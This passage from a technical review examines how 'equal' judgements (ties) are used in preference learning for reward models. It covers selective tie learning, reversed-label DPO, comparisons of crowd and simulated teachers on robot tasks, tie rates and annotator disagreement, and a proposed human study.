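The second point is good evidence that the content of the ties matters, since a ten-point difference can't come from the number of pairs. It doesn't explain why uninformative ties gained 13 points over no ties. These ties had random winners and some remaining spurious contrast, so they may have worked the same way but more weakly, or the extra training may have helped on its own. The first point comes from a different model and task. The missing control is a language model trained on the same number of additional single preferences.

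### Choosing which ties to use

If ties differ this much in value, it makes sense to choose among them. *Selective Tie Learning*, released by Moya and colleagues in October 2026, calculates how much each tie changes a model's reliance on spurious features. To a first approximation, the effect is the product of two factors. One is the strength of the tie's pull, which grows with the pair's current reward gap and is zero when there is no gap. The other is whether the pull acts against the model's current reliance, once the rest of the training data has had its effect.

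The second factor can be negative, so even a correct tie can make matters worse. Suppose the model gives a weight of 3 to length and 1 to politeness, neither of which matters. In a tied pair, answer A is longer by 1 and less polite by 2, so its score is higher by 3 − 2 = 1. Training closes this gap by lowering the weight on length and raising the weight on politeness. If we ignore the other training data, the gap closes when the weights are 2.8 and 1.4. If politeness varies twice as much as length among ordinary answers, the total influence of the two features, measured as their average squared contribution to score gaps between ordinary answers, rises from 13 to 15.7.

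To calculate the second factor, the learner has to know which features are spurious and how the whole training loss curves around the current weights. Moya and colleagues therefore propose a much cheaper rule that uses only the reward gaps:

1. Train a model on the single preferences.
2. Use it to calculate the reward gap for every tie in the pool.
3. Keep the ties with the largest gaps in either direction, up to the number wanted.
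4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the single preferences and the chosen ties.

They prove that this rule is the best on average among those that use only the gaps, if the spurious differences in ties are normally distributed and follow the same pattern as those in ordinary pairs. The expected benefit of a tie with gap Δ is then proportional to Δ · tanh(Δ/2), so it is nearly six times as large for a gap of 3 as for a gap of 1.

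The rule worked well in their tests. On a new version of the hotel task, accuracy with correlations reversed was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by the rule and 74.6% with 500 chosen at random. Even 300 chosen ties beat 750 random ones. Since both models trained on the same number of pairs, the difference can't be due to extra data. (The new task has a weaker correlation and a different format, so its scores aren't comparable with the 87% above.)

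A second task used real pairs of safe and unsafe answers, to which the researchers added small blue diamond emojis. The safe answer was always better, and in training it usually had more diamonds. To make a tie, they paired a safe answer with a copy that had no diamonds. When the correlation between safety and diamonds was reversed, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 chosen ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones.

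*Selective Tie Learning* also tests whether ties merely teach a model to penalise the spurious feature. Such a model would score well when the correlation is reversed but badly when the feature is unrelated to quality. In the unrelated case, the paper's linear model reached 71.0% accuracy without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with 100 chosen ones, so the gain on reversed correlations did not come merely from penalising the feature. Ties slightly reduced accuracy on familiar pairs, from 86.0% to 84.2% with the full pool of 500, much as in the example with noisy readings.

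### Reversing the labels

Balanced labels reduce the mean bias but don't eliminate it. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, try to cancel it by giving every tie the label opposite to the bias.

Yamamoto and Kawahara were teaching language models new facts. In each training pair, the preferred answer was a prepared correct one, and the rejected answer was the model's own. Ordinary DPO treats the model's answer as worse, but another language model checked the facts in one dataset and judged about two thirds of the rejected answers correct. Those pairs differed only in style, such as length and wording. They were ties, but the dataset recorded them all as preferences for the prepared answer, and so for its style.

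Yamamoto and Kawahara trained on the pairs with a factual difference as usual. For the ties, they reversed the label, so that the model's own answer won, and multiplied the loss by (1 − p)/p, where p is again the share of ties. With two factual pairs and three ties, for example, the multiplier is 2/3. At the start of training, every pair has an equally strong effect before weighting. The two factual pairs push the reward model towards the prepared style with a total strength of 2, and the three ties push it away with a strength of 3 × 2/3 = 2. These effects cancel, but the factual pairs still train the model to prefer correct facts.

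The bias cancels exactly only if the style difference is the same in every pair. This is plausible when all the preferred answers follow one template and one model wrote all the rejected ones. In ordinary preference data, where one preferred answer is longer and another is more polite, reversing the labels could overcorrect some features and miss others. Balanced labels don't require a constant style difference, and they stop affecting the model once it gives both answers the same reward. Reversed labels have no such stopping point, and Yamamoto and Kawahara had to limit the amount of training. Cancelling the mean bias also doesn't address leakage.

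On questions about a set of stories, the model scored 56.2% before preference training. After training, it scored 59.2% with reversed labels and 56.0% with ordinary DPO at the same learning rate. When Yamamoto and Kawahara used ordinary DPO but filtered out pairs whose rejected answer was correct, no combination of filter and learning rate gained more than 0.6 points. This suggests that training on the ties with the right labels helped more than discarding them. The gain is not very secure, though, because each score is the best reached during training, and over three random seeds the reversed-label method averaged 58.6% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points.

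The results were clearer on a test of facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year. The score fell from 0.885 to 0.738 with ordinary DPO and rose to 0.982 with reversed labels, although with only one seed. Neither test breaks a training correlation, so they show that recording ties as preferences does harm, but they don't show better generalisation of the kind Moya and colleagues measured. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not try random labels on their ties, so nobody has yet compared the two remedies directly.

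### Ties that only look equal

In nearly all the tests of tie training, the experimenters knew the true value of every option, but a human teacher can only judge how good an answer looks. Two answers that the teacher judges equal may differ in many ways, but not in how good they look to the teacher. Training on such ties therefore does not discourage a model from rewarding good appearance, which is perhaps the most important spurious feature.

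Equal judgements can also harm generalisation. Suppose two research summaries look equally convincing, but one contains an invented citation that the teacher didn't notice. Training on this tie reduces any weight the model had given to honest citations.

The researchers who proposed tie training accept that it can't take a model beyond the best judgement available. They designed it to stop models learning the wrong lesson from correct labels, not to correct wrong labels. They argue that it can still help when better judgement is available but more expensive. Suppose hurried labellers produce most of the preferences, and a few experts check a smaller set of pairs thoroughly. The experts may judge two answers equal even though one appeals more to a hurried reader. Training on those ties reduces the weight the model gives to superficial appeal, but doesn't remove any errors that the experts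 share.

This reply is reasonable, but it means that the quality of the ties matters more than their number. It also creates a problem for choosing ties by their reward gap, because a large gap on a tied pair may come from the model's reliance on a spurious feature or from a real difference that the teacher missed. If 50 ties in a pool of 1,000 are mistaken and have the largest gaps, a learner that keeps the top 100 will train on a set that is half wrong. *Selective Tie Learning* avoided this by building its ties from copies of the same answer, and its method for natural data would need a similar guarantee that the edits left quality unchanged.

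Moya and colleagues argue that a learner need not know which features are spurious, because varied ties will differ in many of them at once. A language model could produce such ties by rewriting an answer in many respects without changing its quality, and people could then confirm that the two versions are equally good. This would be very useful if it worked, since nobody can list every feature that a large model might pick up. But in the experiments with hotels, emojis and a small network, the researchers added the spurious features themselves and used ties that varied exactly those features. No published test of tie training has yet used naturally occurring preferences and ties to reduce a bias such as the preference for long or flattering answers.

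## Do results from simulated teachers hold for people?

In nearly all the robot experiments on equal judgements, the teacher was a program. This helps because the experimenter knows the true reward and can count wrong answers and unjustified ties. Simulated answers are also quick to collect, so the experimenter can run each setting many times. With the teachers that Lee and colleagues designed, an experimenter can switch on one fault at a time. Human teachers have several faults at once, and nobody has written down the reward they have in mind.

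Simulation also makes three assumptions that matter for ties. First, ties depend only on the gap in true reward, never on a confusing clip or conflicting criteria. Second, the program applies the same threshold δ to every pair at any given moment, whereas a person may spot a stumble at once and miss a large change in speed. Third, the reward that produces the labels also scores the finished agent. If people care about something this reward omits, such as a natural gait, they will look like worse teachers even when other people prefer the agents they trained.

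### A crowd and a program teach the same robot

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, made the most direct comparison of simulated and human teachers. They trained the two-legged Walker robot to stand, walk and run, with ten rounds of feedback, the last at step 190,000 of 500,000. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. They could prefer either clip, call the two equally preferred, or answer "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the pair's label. "Equally preferred" gave a half label, and the learner discarded pairs labelled "cannot tell", which were at most 27 of the 200. Each run then trained on 100 of the remaining pairs. In all, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 answers.

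The program was an oracle that answered "equal" only if two total rewards were identical, and it never gave that answer in the first round. The experiment therefore compares people who use ties with a program that almost never does. The experiment has no counterpart to B-Pref's Equal teacher.

The scores below are normalised returns, where 1 means the agent earned as much true reward as an agent trained on the true reward for the same time.

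| Period | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round, same clips | crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | program | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0–190,000 | crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | program | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000–500,000 | crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After one round, agents trained on the crowd's preferences did better on all three tasks than agents trained on the program's, even though the score is the program's own reward. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties are the reason, since the crowd called some of the early pairs equal while the program always picked a winner. That would fit the B-Pref results, where Equal often beat Oracle, but they did not test it, and the crowd's preferences may have differed from the program's in other ways. A simple control would be to relabel the same clips with a simulated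 teacher that has a threshold for calling pairs equal. If the crowd's lead disappeared, ties would be the likely explanation. The lead was also brief, and averaged over the first 190,000 steps, the two sets of agents differ by no more than 0.02.

Once feedback stopped, the agents taught by the program pulled ahead, especially at standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to guide an agent whose behaviour is already close to the target. Their data on agreement make this explanation less certain. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, and elsewhere in the paper they take this rise as a sign that choosing had become easier.

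People may have agreed with one another on a standard that differs from the simulator's reward. The crowd taught one agent to walk, but it runs, with both feet off the ground at some moments. Nobody asked people to compare the finished agents, so we don't know whether the crowd's agents were worse or just different. The crowd-taught training runs on each task all used the same pool of labels, so the spread between them doesn't show how much a different crowd would change the scores.

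### Agreement is not the same as usefulness

In the first round, the crowd's label matched the program's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Agreement was lowest on running, where the two sets of agents scored most alike, and Metcalf and colleagues conclude that teachers need not agree closely to produce similar agents. The evidence for this is thin, because a score near 1 at that stage only means that an agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward for an equally short time, which had probably not learned to run either.

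They also tried keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most. With one round of labels, they trained agents on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random:

| Pairs kept | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random pairs beat high-agreement pairs on standing and walking, and the difference on running was within a standard deviation. Low-agreement pairs were worst throughout. Since only 173 pairs had labels, the high and low sets shared 27 pairs, which reduces the contrast between them. A mixture seems to work best. CLARIFY likewise did worse when its queries covered only the clearest pairs. A set of obvious comparisons may leave out distinctions the agent needs next.

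### Do the rankings of algorithms survive?

Even if scores change with the teacher, simulation could still show which of two methods is better. *Preference Transformer* (2023) offers a partial check of this. It introduced a reward model that takes a clip's history into account and gives some moments more weight than others. Its developers labelled the clips themselves, trained three kinds of reward model on those labels, and repeated the training with labels from a program.

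On maze and robot-arm tasks, the three models ranked in the same order whether the labels came from a program or from people. On running and hopping tasks, a simpler recurrent network outscored the new model with the program's labels, averaging 85.6 to 80.1, but the new model led with human labels, 83.7 to 71.0. This reversal depends on one of the four datasets, in which scores varied widely between runs. Without that dataset, the new model leads with both sets of labels.

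The scores changed more than their ranking did when human labels replaced the program's. The most basic reward model averaged 79.6 on these tasks with the program's labels and 62.4 with human ones. A simulated experiment could therefore make a simple reward model look adequate when it would do poorly with a real teacher.

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison with about 100 paid workers who had no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. Most tasks had 2,000 labelled pairs. With one standard learning algorithm and a basic reward network, the crowd's labels led to nearly the same average score as a program's on simulated locomotion (73.3 against 73.7) and somewhat lower averages on mazes (55.9 against 58.9) and hand manipulation (49.3 against 53.5). With another algorithm, the crowd's labels led to a much lower locomotion score than the program's (51.9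 against 74.8), but a higher one when a transformer replaced the basic reward network (71.8 against 63.3). The effect of replacing a program with people therefore depends heavily on the learning algorithm and the reward network.

The crowd's labels also gave higher average scores than the simulated teacher's on all five Atari games that Yuan and colleagues tested. Three of the differences are tiny, so most of the evidence comes from Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Qbert (11,302 against 8,171). Each score is an average of only three runs. Neither comparison varied how ties were handled, so both are evidence about human labels in general but don't show whether a gain from ties found with simulated teachers would hold with people.

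### People can separate clips that earn the same reward

The gains from ties may not carry over to human teachers. The largest gain in Liu and colleagues' robot experiments came on Point_mass_easy, where many ties were between two balls that had both missed the target. A person who watched two such clips would probably prefer the ball that stopped closer. In a similar task, Yuan and colleagues tell their workers that if two ant-like robots in a maze are both in trouble, the one clearly closer to the target is the better choice. People might therefore give single preferences for many of the pairs that the simulated teacher called ties, and the learner would then have less need of a special loss for ties.

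Human choices in a delivery task support the same conclusion. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 judgements from 50 people who had learned the task's rewards as sums of money. Among pairs of segments with the same difference in total reward, people's choices still depended on how much each segment had improved the vehicle's position. Predictions based on total reward had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.62, compared with 0.57 for predictions based on regret and 0.69 for guessing. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that is about to hit a wall and another that has just escaped with a scrape. The first has earned more reward so far, but they suspect that most people would prefer the second.

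The opposite mismatch occurs early in training, when B-Pref's threshold is close to zero. The program then picks a winner between two fallen robots if one has earned slightly more, while a person may reasonably call them equally bad. The threshold later rises, which tends to produce more ties. But in Metcalf and colleagues' crowd, ties on the standing task became steadily rarer. On walking and running, ties were about as common as preferences in the last round, although the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether they were rising or falling by then.

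### How often do people answer "equal"?

Published rates for control tasks are scarce, and the wording of the option differs from study to study.

| Study | Option offered | Use in training | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | "equally preferred" | half label | at most 25–42% of pairs, first round |
| Metcalf and colleagues | "cannot tell" | discarded | up to 13.5% of pairs |
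| Yuan and colleagues | equal "if both videos perform similarly" | half label | not reported |
| *Preference Transformer* | neutral, if the teacher "cannot decide" | same preference for both clips | not reported |
| Knox and colleagues | "can't tell", separate from "same" | excluded | at most about 28% of answers |

The upper limits for ties in the first row are the shares of pairs where the crowd's majority label differed from the program's, which were 29% for standing, 25% for walking and 42% for running. The program never answered "equal", so every tie in the majority labels counts as a mismatch. Individuals may have answered "equal" more or less often than the majority labels show.

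The figure for the delivery task is also an upper limit. The 50 people each judged 40 to 50 pairs, giving 2,000 to 2,500 answers, of which 1,812 remain in the dataset. So at most 28% of the answers can have been "can't tell". In the CLARIFY experiment, the human labellers stated no preference on 37% to 47% of pairs.

A designer cannot predict the share of ties on a new task from these numbers, because the instructions alone can change it. In *Preference Transformer*'s walking and hopping tasks, a teacher who finds two robots almost tied on the main criterion has to choose by distance travelled. For two of the driving tasks, Yuan and colleagues allow "equal" only if a list of rules has failed to separate the cars and their average speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. Looser instructions would produce more ties from the same clips.

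### Similarity, conflict, inattention and disagreement

An "equal" answer may mean that two clips look alike, but the options above allow other meanings. A teacher who "cannot decide" may also find a clip unreadable or the criteria in conflict, although instructions that rank the criteria prevent many such conflicts.

Sometimes the instructions give "equal" several meanings within one task. Yuan and colleagues also had workers compare walking robots on separate attributes. For torso height, workers were to answer "equal" when they found it hard to see which was higher. For leg preference, they were to answer "equal" if the robot used both legs normally. Both answers become the label (0.5, 0.5), although the first reflects a limit of the worker's perception and the second describes a normal gait.

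Inattention is harder to detect. The kappa of 0.1 in Metcalf and colleagues' first round is more likely due to the early clips, in which the robot moves almost at random, than to careless answering, which would produce a similar value. Agreement rose later with workers from the same platform. Training and checks can also help. On a left-turn driving task, Yuan and colleagues found that worked examples improved accuracy, and that adding a filter based on expert answers raised agreement with the experts to 98%. Knox and colleagues removed people who failed a comprehension test or preferred to drive into a sheep.

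Disagreement between people can also look like indifference once their answers are averaged. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) reports average preference scores for groups of robot-hand behaviours. Some averages are close to neutral, but some labellers disagreed, so a neutral average need not mean that individuals saw no difference.

The problem is larger in language-model data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators per pair. Annotators disagreed about the better answer on about 39% of pairs, even after the researchers left out pairs on which everyone had answered "tie" or had only a slight preference. If two annotators strongly prefer a short answer and two strongly prefer a long one, training on all four judgements pulls the reward gap to zero, as a half label does,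 although nobody judged the answers equal. A model could then wrongly learn that length doesn't matter to these annotators.

Metcalf and colleagues instead use a majority vote. If 26 people prefer one clip and 24 the other, the label is a single preference, and a half label requires people to have chosen "equally preferred" themselves. Disagreement therefore doesn't produce ties, but the learner treats a narrow majority like a unanimous one.

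### What developers discard

This distinction matters for filters like the Llama 3 developers' filter described earlier. Discarding pairs that a labeller calls similar removes weak preferences, but it would keep many of MultiPref's disputed pairs, because at least some annotators had clear preferences about them. Filtering out disagreement requires several judgements of each pair, which cost more to collect.

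Researchers have since trained language models on near-ties instead of discarding them, as in the 2025 and 2026 experiments described earlier. Those experiments don't show that developers of large commercial models have changed their practice.

### A test with people as teachers and judges

Bıyık and colleagues' user study had no tie button. A direct test of the button would randomly assign people to one of two interfaces. Both would offer "left is better", "right is better" and "can't tell", and one would also offer "about equal". Including "can't tell" in both would make people less likely to mark clips as ties when they can't interpret them.

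Everyone would judge pairs from the same recorded clips, in the same random order, for 30 minutes. The limit should be on time rather than the number of answers, because a hard choice may take longer than pressing "about equal". Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per judgement, which would give 360 to 600 answers in half an hour.

The experimenter would train a separate reward model and agent for each teacher. Cheng and colleagues did this with their five labellers to keep their preferences separate. They also shuffled the pairs from two competing algorithms, and no labeller knew which algorithm a pair came from. For each teacher with the tie button, the experimenter would train two agents from the same answers, one with ties kept as half labels and one with ties discarded. The difference between those agents measures what the ties contribute. The difference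 between the agents trained without ties and the forced-choice agents shows whether the button also improves the remaining preferences.

Some extra questions would help to explain the ties:

- About 20 pairs appear twice, with left and right swapped. A tie based on similarity should usually recur.
- A few pairs have an obvious winner. "About equal" on these suggests inattention.
- After a sample of ties, the teacher says whether the clips looked alike or each was better in a different way.
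- Before the main task, teachers judge some pairs by a reward they have been given. This calibration, borrowed from Ghosal and colleagues, could also estimate each person's threshold.

Other people would then judge the finished agents without knowing which interface produced them. They should be able to answer "equal", including when both agents fail. In *Preference Transformer*'s human evaluation, the judges were its own developers, and they skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally. This makes sense for comparing successful behaviour, but it hides how often a method fails.

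The number of teachers matters more than the number of clips, since each teacher supplies one independent result. The experiment needs about 64 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. At least one task, such as a backflip, should have no written reward. On the others, the experimenter should also score every agent with the simulator's reward, to see how often the human judges prefer the agent with the lower score.
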